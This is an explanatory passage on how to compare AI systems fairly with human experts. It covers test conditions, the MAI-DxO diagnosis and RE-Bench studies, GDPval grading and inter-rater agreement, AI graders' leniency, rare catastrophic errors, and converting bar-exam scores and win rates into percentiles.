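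In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes competence, which is what a person or machine is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular test. He argues that a failure may reflect the test's demands rather than a lack of ability, in people as in machines. In his examples from image recognition, software confidently labels some images as objects when people see only meaningless patterns. The software had to pick from a fixed list of labels, while people were free to say that they saw nothing, so their different answers did not necessarily show that machines see very differently from us. When Firestone and a colleague asked people to pick out the machine's label from a set of options, people chose correctly much more often than chance would predict.

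Firestone recommends putting the machine's restrictions on people, putting people's restrictions on the machine, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. This is good advice for measuring ability, but it is less useful for assessing claims about work. A tax system that can't read scanned forms may be able to apply tax law correctly, but a firm whose clients send scanned forms still can't use it. Any failure is also easy to blame on the test. Evaluators can check by removing the suspected obstacle and running the task again. If the system still fails, the obstacle wasn't the main reason.

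The table lists the conditions that an assessor should fix, or at least report.

| Condition | What to fix or report | Side usually favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The software and data each side can use | People, because developers designed most professional software for human eyes and hands |
| Reference material | Whether each side may look things up | AI if neither may, because models have already learned from an enormous amount of text |
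| Colleagues | Whom or what each side may consult | AI, which can run as several agents while the expert works alone |
| Time | The limit, and whether it includes reading and setting up | AI under short limits, and people under long ones, though less than they used to be |
| Number of attempts | How many tries each side gets, and which one counts | AI, because another try is cheap |
| Cost | What each side's attempt costs in pay and computing | People, because far more money usually goes into an expert's attempt |
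| Familiarity with the format | Practice beforehand, and how each side gives its answers | AI, because developers adjust models and scaffolds to similar tests |

A test's design can reverse any of these tendencies. For example, if researchers compare a model's average attempt with the best result from three experts, the number of attempts favours people.

### Physicians with and without textbooks

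The developers of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, have now reported physicians' scores under two sets of rules, and the results show how much one of these conditions can matter. The first set was used in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the study in which physicians averaged 20 percent and the system scored at least 80 percent. The study turned difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. Each starts with a few sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and respiratory failure. The physician or AI system then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis.

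A language model with the full case file reveals only the findings that participants ask for. If they request a test result that isn't in the file, the model makes up one that fits the case. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, and participants could tell from this that they were on the wrong track.

MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests and one checks the others' work. After they debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis.

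The physicians Microsoft compared with its AI had a median of 12 years' experience. They could not use search engines, textbooks or AI, or consult colleagues or specialists, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. *Microsoft Says Its AI Medical Tool is 4x Better Than Doctors* reports that Microsoft wanted a fair comparison with raw human performance. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the excluded resources define modern medical practice. They also thought 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

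Microsoft's closed-book rule favored the models, because they retain much of what they have read and doctors forget most of it. But with free access to the web, doctors could have looked up the answers, which the journal had already published. The models may also have seen some of the answers, and Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases hidden during development partly to check for this.

*Science* published a peer-reviewed version of the study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic tool, on October 22, 2026. It compared the tool with general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet, according to the Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO was 83 percent accurate, compared with 36 percent for physicians with these references and 22 percent for physicians without them (박, 2026, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO'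 공개*).

If the physicians were otherwise similar, access to textbooks and the internet raised their accuracy by 14 points and cut the system's lead from 61 points to 47. Carvalho and colleagues were therefore right that the ban on references mattered, but it accounted for a little under a quarter of the lead.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. On scenarios from a large database of emergency admissions, MAI-DxO led physicians by 33 points, 80 percent to 47. Journals publish cases because they are unusual, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient elsewhere. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this hard, and that neither took part. The result is good evidence that the system beats a lone generalist on cases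 outside the generalist's usual work, but it doesn't show that the system diagnoses as well as a senior specialist.

The simulated panel can't explain much of the system's lead over doctors working alone, even if it gave the system an unfair advantage. Сизов reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5, with only a short, simple prompt, scored 78.9 percent on the journal cases, and that MAI-DxO added about four points. MAI-DxO helped GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 72 to almost 87 percent, but made no real difference to that model on the emergency cases.

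Critics also said the small gains showed that Microsoft's own contribution was modest. Microsoft's researchers replied that improvements naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible score, and a spokesperson added that MAI-DxO is also meant to cut costs. The reply is reasonable, since with GPT-5 the system cut the cost of a journal case by about $3,000, from around $8,400. But it doesn't address the missing specialists.

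These costs cover tests and visits, and they affect whether the comparison is fair because a participant who orders more tests gets more information. In the 2025 version, costs averaged $2,963 per case for the physicians and $7,184 for MAI-DxO at its most accurate setting. At a cheaper setting, MAI-DxO averaged $2,397 and still diagnosed 79.9 percent of the cases correctly, so extra tests don't explain its lead.

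A planned study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston should be a fairer test. Patients will get their normal care, including consultations with specialists, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will then compare its recommendations with the doctors'.

### Two hours or thirty-two

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that the time limit alone could determine whether people or AI performed better. It gave seven research-engineering tasks to AI agents and to 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. One task was to speed up code for a graphics chip.

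| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high |

A company could accurately quote the first row to advertise its agents, as could a sceptic quoting the last row to dispute their ability. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they had results while the experts were still learning the task. The ratio at two hours also makes the agents look better than they were. Everyone received a starting solution that scored zero, and a score four times the experts' may still be low if theirs was very low.

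The 32-hour total adds up separate attempts, of which only the best counts. The experts' result is the best of four eight-hour attempts, while agents could divide the same total into many short ones. The comparison therefore changed the number of attempts along with the time. Even so, people gained more than agents from the larger total time.

The models in that study, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, are now very old. By November 2026, METR had seen later models finish some week-long tasks. A newer comparison of experts and models on AI research also suggests that people no longer have a reliable advantage on long tasks, at least where a computer can score the result.

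### One programmer for both sides

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made that comparison in *TasteVal* to measure research judgement separately from programming skill. Researchers often call this judgement "taste". It includes choosing a problem, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, and *TasteVal* tests the last two.

Experts and AI systems described their experiments in words. The same coding model, Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. It wasn't told whether a description came from a person or an AI system. Each side could use one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for up to 40 hours of computing within a total of 120 hours. Time spent thinking didn't count towards the 40. The eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret, covered areas such as selecting training data for a language model.

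The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The experts were paid to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much chip time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. Suppose the expert reaches her final score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20. The model's multiplier is 40 divided by 20, or 2. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert had reached after 10, its multiplier is 10 divided by 40, or 0.25.

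Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It probably needs less chip time than the best expert, but eight tasks are too few to measure the difference precisely. OpenAI's o1, from the same generation as the models in *RE-Bench*, had a multiplier of 0.07. Newer models also make better use of a long computing budget. After the first 30 hours of computing, 21 percent of GPT-5's attempts improved, compared with 43 percent for Claude Fable 5.1.

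Several conditions favoured the experts, which makes the result more convincing. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt on each task with the average of the model's six attempts. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay, about 32 times the $282 cost of an attempt by Opus 5.5. Spending more on the model might well have improved its results, since an earlier model, Opus 5.0, did better when it did more thinking.

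The shared programmer may have favoured the AI systems, though. Many researchers look at their own code and data as they go, but here they had to rely on written descriptions and reports. To check whether this arrangement held back a model, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do the whole job itself. Its multiplier hardly changed, going from 0.84 with the shared programmer to 0.80 without. They did not run the same check on the experts, who may have been held back more by giving up their usual way of working.

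The tasks also suit machines because each gives a quick, reliable score after every experiment. Researchers at the frontier often have to work out for themselves whether they are making progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had done only the normal version, so their results might have fallen as far without the score.

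The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of measure. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months. These rates can differ because newer models can reach an expert's score much sooner than older ones without going far beyond it.

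*TasteVal* provides little evidence about whether experts or models are more original, because none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either. The experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

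*TasteVal* supports the claim that Opus 5.5 can match or beat strong researchers working without AI advice when the task is to improve a measurable result on a problem someone else has set. For a claim about senior researchers, the largest omission is the choice of problem, because they also have to decide which problems should get computing power.

### Choosing the opponent

Physicians without textbooks and researchers without AI advice both worked under restrictions they wouldn't normally accept. Whether such people are the right comparison group depends on what the assessor wants to know. All the scores in the table are invented. In it, a hypothetical AI system working alone scores 80 percent on a set of tax files.

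| Opponent | Opponent's score | Question the comparison answers | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior accountant working from memory | 55% | Does the system do better than a specialist can with no help? | It does, by 25 points |
| Senior accountant with ordinary tools but no AI | 76% | Is the system's work as good as a specialist normally delivers? | It is slightly better on these files |
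| Senior accountant using the system | 88% | What does the specialist still add? | Eight points, which the firm would lose if the system worked alone |

One reason to test experts without aids is to isolate their own skill. If accountants can search the web, a good score may partly reflect a good search engine, and two assessors who allow different websites may get different results. Professions set closed-book exams for similar reasons. But clients pay accountants for work done with reference materials, so a system that beats accountants only when they have none has not matched the work they normally do.

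Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that researchers should give much more attention to people and AI working together. They object that contests between the two steer developers towards replacing workers and give no credit for asking useful questions or admitting uncertainty. They would keep tests of AI alone for quick screening, use simulated users during development, and bring in real participants as a system approaches release. Their main concern is where AI development is heading, but the proposal also helps an employer, who can usually give the accountant the system instead of choosing between them.

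Kulveit and colleagues accept that testing pairs is slow and expensive, but simulated users probably don't get tired or make biased decisions the way people do. An assessor also can't assume that a pair will beat the AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which people and AI together judged medical evidence more accurately than either did alone. In another, on creative work, experts did worse when a language model wrote the main content, because they stuck too closely to its draft. If the accountants in the example had scored 74 percent with the system's help, they would have made its work worse.

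A claim of senior-specialist level is best tested against an expert with ordinary tools, because specialists use those tools to produce the work that defines the level. But for many specialists, AI is now an ordinary tool. If the assessor allows it, the standard rises whenever a better model comes out, and the test partly compares the system with itself. If the assessor bans it, accountants who now rely on it may be out of practice without it, much as the physicians were without their textbooks.

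Barring the human specialists from using AI is still the better choice for testing whether a system works at senior-specialist level, because it keeps the standard roughly fixed and lets assessors compare systems from different years. In the hypothetical accounting test, the accountants should therefore use their usual software with its AI features switched off. If the firm also wants to decide whether it still needs the accountants, it should have a second group of accountants work on the same files with the system's help.

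## Grading expert work

Someone has to judge whether the accountant's work or the AI system's is better. This is easy if the task has one right answer, such as the tax due on a simple return. It is much harder if a client asks how to pass a family business to her children, because two good advisers could recommend different plans.

One option is blind pairwise comparison, in which an expert picks the better of two unlabelled plans, as in the hypothetical accounting test. It suits work whose quality experts can recognise more easily than define, and it compares the system directly with a person. But it shows only which plan the expert preferred, so the chosen plan may still be bad, and a hurried grader may choose whichever looks more professional.

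Another way to grade expert work is with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for the family business plan might give 30 points for correct tax calculations, 25 for a lawful ownership structure, 25 for a realistic timetable and 20 for a clear explanation. Rubrics show why a plan lost points, and they work best when a profession largely agrees on what good work contains. But a plan earns no credit for anything the rubric's writer didn't think of, such as the deadline in Anna's condo case, and a plan with an unlawful ownership structure could still score 75 out of 100.

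The cheapest option is an AI grader, a language model that compares the plans or applies the rubric in place of an expert. It can grade thousands of plans overnight, so it suits developers who retest a system after every change. Its verdicts mean little until someone has checked a sample against experts' verdicts.

### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies blind pairwise comparison to a wide range of office work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, it takes the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60 percent of the work is digital. The 44 occupations include lawyers and financial managers but also order clerks, concierges and rental clerks, so an average over all of them is weak evidence about senior specialists in particular.

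The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. To qualify, they needed at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and management, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants.

Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work by the professional who wrote the request. In one task, a private golf club in Hawaii needs an illustrated PDF that shows its concierges how to enter reservations. At least three people, and five on average, reviewed each task. A reviewer from the same occupation checked that the task was typical and that a colleague could do it with the information supplied.

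The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them and used these for its comparisons. A professional needs about seven hours to complete a task. Other experts from the same occupation ranked the unlabelled work and explained their choices. Each model did each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading a single model took roughly a year of full-time expert work.

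The grading wasn't perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't edit the text, in which OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An assessor can check whether graders recognized AI work by asking them, after they give their verdict, to guess which work came from a machine.

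### Results by model and file format

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6 percent. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 three months later. The April 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Date of result | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
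| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | April 2026 | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |

GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI designed it for harder questions. With 220 tasks, a rate near 85 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the top five models are too close to rank.

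In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested newer models on GDPval-AA v2, its own version of the test, and found GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Fable 5. The results tables that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September did not include GDPval.

A win-or-tie rate flatters the AI system a little, because every tie counts in its favour. Suppose two equally good accountants win 40 comparisons each and tie 20. Each has a win-or-tie rate of 60 percent. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues nevertheless treats 50 percent as the line of parity. The hypothetical accounting test avoids the problem by comparing wins with losses. (Nor does a rate of 85 percent put a model at the 85th percentile of professionals.)

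Results also differed by file format. In 2025 Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did best on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to Claude being better at layout, but caution that the occupations that produce plain text also differ from the rest. GPT-5 was strong on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs.

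A longer prompt, which told GPT-5 to turn its pages into images and inspect them, removed the squares and reduced the rate of egregious formatting errors in PowerPoint files from 86 to 64 percent. The model's win rate rose by 5 points. Graders can reasonably count presentation because clients care about it, but the 5-point rise is not evidence of better professional judgement. Graders could score substance and appearance separately. Artificial Analysis does something similar in another test, AA-Briefcase, where GPT-5.6 Sol came second overall but first for presentation.

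OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that GDPval tells the model what to produce and gives it one try, with no client feedback, whereas a real lawyer might have to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge or on communication between people.

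Experts rated 89 percent of OpenAI's tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear as they would expect at work. But when the researchers cut the requests to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Professionals might have done worse too, so the drop doesn't measure a gap between them and the model. It does suggest that the model's score depended partly on how carefully professionals had written the requests. Senior people often have to work out what a task requires themselves.

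A high rate on GDPval also doesn't mean that AI can do the hardest professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored only 12 percent on its tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance.

A gain on GDPval also doesn't reliably predict how much people will use a model. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) linked larger gains to faster growth in business use, but the correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

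### Measuring agreement between graders

Inter-rater agreement is how consistently different graders give the same verdict on the same work. The raw percentage of matching verdicts overstates it, since two graders deciding pass or fail by coin toss would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

In a hypothetical example, two accountants compare the same 100 pairs of tax files. An AI system prepared one file in each pair, and a person prepared the other.

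| | Second grader prefers the AI's file | Second grader prefers the person's file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader prefers the AI's file | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| First grader prefers the person's file | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 50 plus 20 pairs, or 70 percent. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would prefer the AI's file in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent of pairs and the person's in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent, so they would agree on 54 percent by chance. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

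(0.70 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable for GDPval because the verdicts are ordered, from loss through tie to win. They gave a pair of graders full credit for the same verdict, half credit if only one of them called a tie, and none for opposite verdicts. The expert graders scored 71 percent for agreement, but two people picking win, tie or loss at random with equal probability would score 56 percent. The experts got only about a third of the way from random picking to perfect agreement.

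The win rates are still useful because random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, though they also pull the result towards 50 percent. Leaving ties aside, if the AI's work is really better in 90 of 100 pairs and graders pick the wrong one a fifth of the time, they will prefer the AI's work in only 74. A rate near 50 percent could therefore mean that the work was equally good or that the graders couldn't tell which was better. Random mistakes can't explain a rate of 85 percent, but a shared preference for tidy slides could explain some of it, and adding graders with the same preference wouldn't correct for that.

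### When experts disagree

In a small medical study, the experts' disagreement was larger than the effect the researchers wanted to measure. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI writes better research plans with a package of instructions and analysis tools from AIPOCH, the researchers' employer. Six models planned a study that would use public data on gene activity to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. They produced nine plans without the package and 12 with it. Two experts, who didn't know which plans used the package, rated all 21 from 1 to 7.

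The plans written with the package averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39 points. But the two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by 0.67 points on average. Their intraclass correlation, which compares the variation in ratings between plans with the variation between raters, was −0.15. Yao and colleagues therefore call the result exploratory and do not conclude that the package works.

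A negative number can occur in a small sample when the plans differ less than the raters do, and here nearly all the plans seem to have been rated around 5 out of 7. The experts could roughly agree that the plans were fairly good without agreeing on which were better, so the negative number doesn't mean that they held opposite views of good research. An average over a thousand plans could show a difference of 0.39 quite clearly even if the raters disagreed by more than that, but an average over 21 plans could not.

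Goldfarb and colleagues, whose company builds automated graders, describe several ways to reduce disagreement among experts. Before joining a panel, experts practise on cases that others have already scored and on deliberately ambiguous ones. They write down a reason for each rating. If they keep disagreeing about a criterion, the company rewrites it, since the wording is often the cause. A senior expert settles individual cases, and a larger group votes on those where reasonable experts still differ.

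With this method, two experts who judged the neutrality of AI answers about the news reached an agreement of 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. They agreed much more than GDPval's graders did, although neutrality is a narrower judgment than the overall quality of a legal brief.

Adjudication produces a single verdict, but the original disagreement still matters, so assessors should publish how closely the graders agreed before adjudication. They should also choose adjudicators by their record of accuracy, since standing among colleagues predicted accuracy poorly in Burgman's workshops.

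Adding graders makes the average score more reliable if each grader has some ability to tell good work from bad. Under the Spearman-Brown formula from psychological testing, the average of *k* graders' scores has a reliability of *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one grader. If *r* is 0.35, the reliability is 0.62 with three graders and 0.83 with nine, but if *r* is zero, it stays at zero however many graders are added.

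Sometimes trained experts remain evenly split because the profession has no settled view. An assessor then can't say either plan is better, but can still check whether experts object to the AI's plan more often than to one another's. If they don't, the plan is within the normal range of professional opinion. That is a weaker claim than "better than a senior adviser", but in some fields it may be the strongest one available.

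### Checking an AI grader

OpenAI also trained an AI grader for GDPval. It agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. If random picking would score 56 percent, the AI grader was 10 points above chance and the experts were 15. The grader also couldn't grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which required internet access. OpenAI did not consider it reliable enough to replace experts.

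The automated grader, which ran on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts when it judged work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Anyone who quotes a win rate should therefore state whether people or a model did the grading and, if it was a model, which company made it.

AI graders can also be far too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 research proposals extracted from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On average, the models approved 74 percent of the proposals whose methods reviewers had scored as weak. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved only 20 percent of the weak proposals but also only 36 percent of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every sound proposal.

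The conference reviewers had read the full papers, while the models saw only the plans, without results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same information the models had, and the models still approved 65 percent of those the researchers considered unsound. The models are no longer the newest, and nobody had adjusted them to match experts' verdicts. But the study shows that an assessor could raise or lower a system's score considerably by rewording the grader's instructions. To prevent this, assessors can settle on the instructions before they see any results, and publish those instructions.

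Adjusting a grader to experts' verdicts helps. Goldfarb and colleagues refine theirs until it agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, or until it stops improving. They found that graders built this way judged news sources much better than unadjusted models did. The company has an interest in that finding, which covers only news. An assessor would also need to repeat the check as AI systems improve, because in GDPval both the experts and the AI grader agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a person's.

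### Rare errors that end careers

An accountant whose work is usually excellent can still lose her licence for mishandling one file, even though the average quality of her work would be almost the same as a careful colleague's.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was in the comparisons it had lost. About half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar". In another 23 percent, the second expert thought the model's work was better. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 percent that were "catastrophic", a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

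GPT-5's win rate was 39 percent, so it lost at most 61 percent of its comparisons, and catastrophic work made up at most about 2 percent of the total. At that rate, an accountant who handled 250 files a year could have four or five catastrophes annually. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may be much safer, but their higher win rates don't establish this, because a slightly dull report and a recommendation to commit fraud each count as one loss.

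The experts did not rate the severity of errors in the professionals' work, so the study can't show whether people make catastrophic errors less often than GPT-5. The study also doesn't count any catastrophic errors in GPT-5's winning work. A fairer test would have separate reviewers check all the work for serious errors without knowing who or what produced it.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how a system could win most comparisons and still be a bad choice. In this example, better work is worth $200 per file to the firm, and a catastrophic error costs $100,000.

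| 1,000 client files | AI system | Senior accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Files on which its or her work is better | 850 | 150 |
| Value of the better work | $170,000 | $30,000 |
| Catastrophic errors | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of those errors | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Net result | −$830,000 | −$70,000 |

An assessor can put a price on errors if a firm knows what they cost, but a misdiagnosis is hard to price. The assessor could instead give zero points to any file with a serious error, as in the Berkeley study's machining task, but one zero among 100 files lowers the average score by a point at most. A separate limit on serious errors, as in the hypothetical accounting test, is better for assessing a claim of senior-specialist level.

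The graders need to agree on what counts as a serious error. Suppose two accountants each flag five of 100 files, but only two files are flagged by both. They agree on 94 percent of the files, but they would agree on 90.5 percent by chance, so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.37. A list of serious errors written before grading starts would help, with entries such as missing a filing deadline or sending one client's records to another.

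Measuring rare errors also takes many files. If a system makes no catastrophic error in *n* files, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. For the 200 files in the hypothetical accounting test, that is 1.5 percent, or 15 times the accountant's rate in the table. Showing that a system makes fewer than one such error in 1,000 files would take about 3,000 files with none. Few assessors can grade that many, but they can add files in which a serious mistake is especially likely and report those results separately.

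A developer could object that firms rarely send out work unchecked, so a partner would catch many of these errors. This is a fair point about the risk to clients, and an assessor could count only the errors a partner misses. But the result would then measure the system and the partner together, and the firm would have to include the partner's time in the cost.

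## Turning scores into a level

Grading the hypothetical accounting test produces a score, such as 71 percent of the available points or 130 wins in 200 comparisons. Someone still has to decide whether that score means the system works at the level of a senior accountant, and every way of deciding requires assumptions beyond the scores themselves.

### Percentiles and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. A percentile like this depends heavily on which test takers the model is compared with.

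The Uniform Bar Exam is scored out of 400, with half of the points from multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain how it had arrived at one for GPT-4. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for a source and found charts from Illinois, which until 2019 published percentiles for its own, similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

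Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. The median score in Illinois, converted to the Uniform Bar Exam scale, was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | About 90th percentile | Not estimated | Not estimated |
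| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th or 48th (the paper gives both) | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. For the last two rows, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and estimated its average and spread from official figures. The last row is much lower because it includes only candidates who passed. In round numbers, GPT-4 beats 62 out of 100 first-time candidates. If 30 of the 100 fail, all with lower scores than GPT-4, then GPT-4 beats only 32 of the 70 who pass, or 46 percent.

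VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. In their defence, the early draft of their paper mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote and mainly compared GPT-4 with the average candidate. OpenAI was the one that put the top 10 percent claim on its website.

For a claim about lawyers, the last row is the most suitable, because people who fail the exam don't become lawyers. Even so, it compares GPT-4 with beginners. The essays are probably closer to a lawyer's work than the multiple-choice questions are, and on the essays GPT-4 did worse than most of the people who passed. (Martínez also questions how the essays were graded, so that figure is less certain than the one for multiple choice.)

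Placing a system at a high percentile also requires a large comparison group. In Barton's accounting study, Claude Opus 5 beat all twelve junior accountants. If the twelve were a random sample, this result places the model at or above the 78th percentile of junior accountants, with 95 percent confidence. A model that beats 78 percent of all junior accountants would have only a 5 percent chance of beating twelve out of twelve (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), and a weaker model would have a smaller chance. By the same calculation, a system would have to beat 29 people out of 29 to show that it is at or above the 90th percentile, and 299 out of 299 for the 99th.

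The Exceptional level on the Levels of AGI scale amounts to a claim that a system is in the top 1 percent of a senior profession. Few assessors could recruit 299 senior accountants, so such a claim will nearly always depend on an assumed bell curve, which is least reliable at its ends.

### From a win rate to a percentile

A system that wins 60 percent of blind comparisons against senior accountants is probably better than more than 60 percent of them. The quality of an accountant's work varies from file to file, so the system sometimes loses to weaker accountants and beats stronger ones, which brings its win rate closer to 50 percent.

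A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let the average quality of people's work vary between accountants with a standard deviation of *s*, and let the quality of each accountant's work vary from file to file with a standard deviation of *w*. The AI's work also varies by *w* from file to file, and on average it is better than the average accountant's by *m*. If a grader compares one of the AI's files with one from a randomly chosen accountant, three things vary: which accountant it is, how good that accountant's file is and how good the AI's file is. Their variances add up to s² + 2w², so the chance that the AI wins is

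Φ(m ÷ √(s² + 2w²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The AI's percentile among the accountants, ranked by the average quality of their work, is Φ(m ÷ s).

Let *s* and *w* both equal 1. To be at the 90th percentile, the AI needs an *m* of 1.28. Dividing that by the square root of 3 gives 0.74, and Φ(0.74) is 77 percent, so the AI has to win about 77 percent of its comparisons. A win rate of 60 percent corresponds to an *m* of 0.44, which puts the AI at about the 67th percentile.

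This is an illustration rather than a rule, because the answer changes with *w*. The table keeps *s* at 1.

| Win rate | Percentile if people's work is steady (*w* = 0.5) | Percentile if *w* = 1 | Percentile if people's work is erratic (*w* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50th | 50th | 50th |
| 60% | 62nd | 67th | 78th |
| 70% | 74th | 82nd | 94th |
| 85% | 90th | 96th | 99.9th |

To use the conversion, an assessor has to estimate *w* by having several accountants prepare the same files and comparing their work with one another's. If the same few people nearly always win, *w* is small. If the results look random, either *w* is large or the accountants are about equally good, and it takes many files per person to tell which. GDPval can't provide this estimate because it has only one professional's version of each task.

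The model also assumes that quality lies on a single scale, that ties don't occur, and that graders always recognise the better file. Random grading mistakes add upsets, so an above-average system's true percentile would be higher than the table shows. If a tidy layout sways graders, the true percentile may be lower. The least realistic assumption is probably that the quality of the AI's own work follows a bell curve. A system may usually produce very good files but occasionally a disastrous one, and its average wouldn't reveal these failures, which matter most to the firm.

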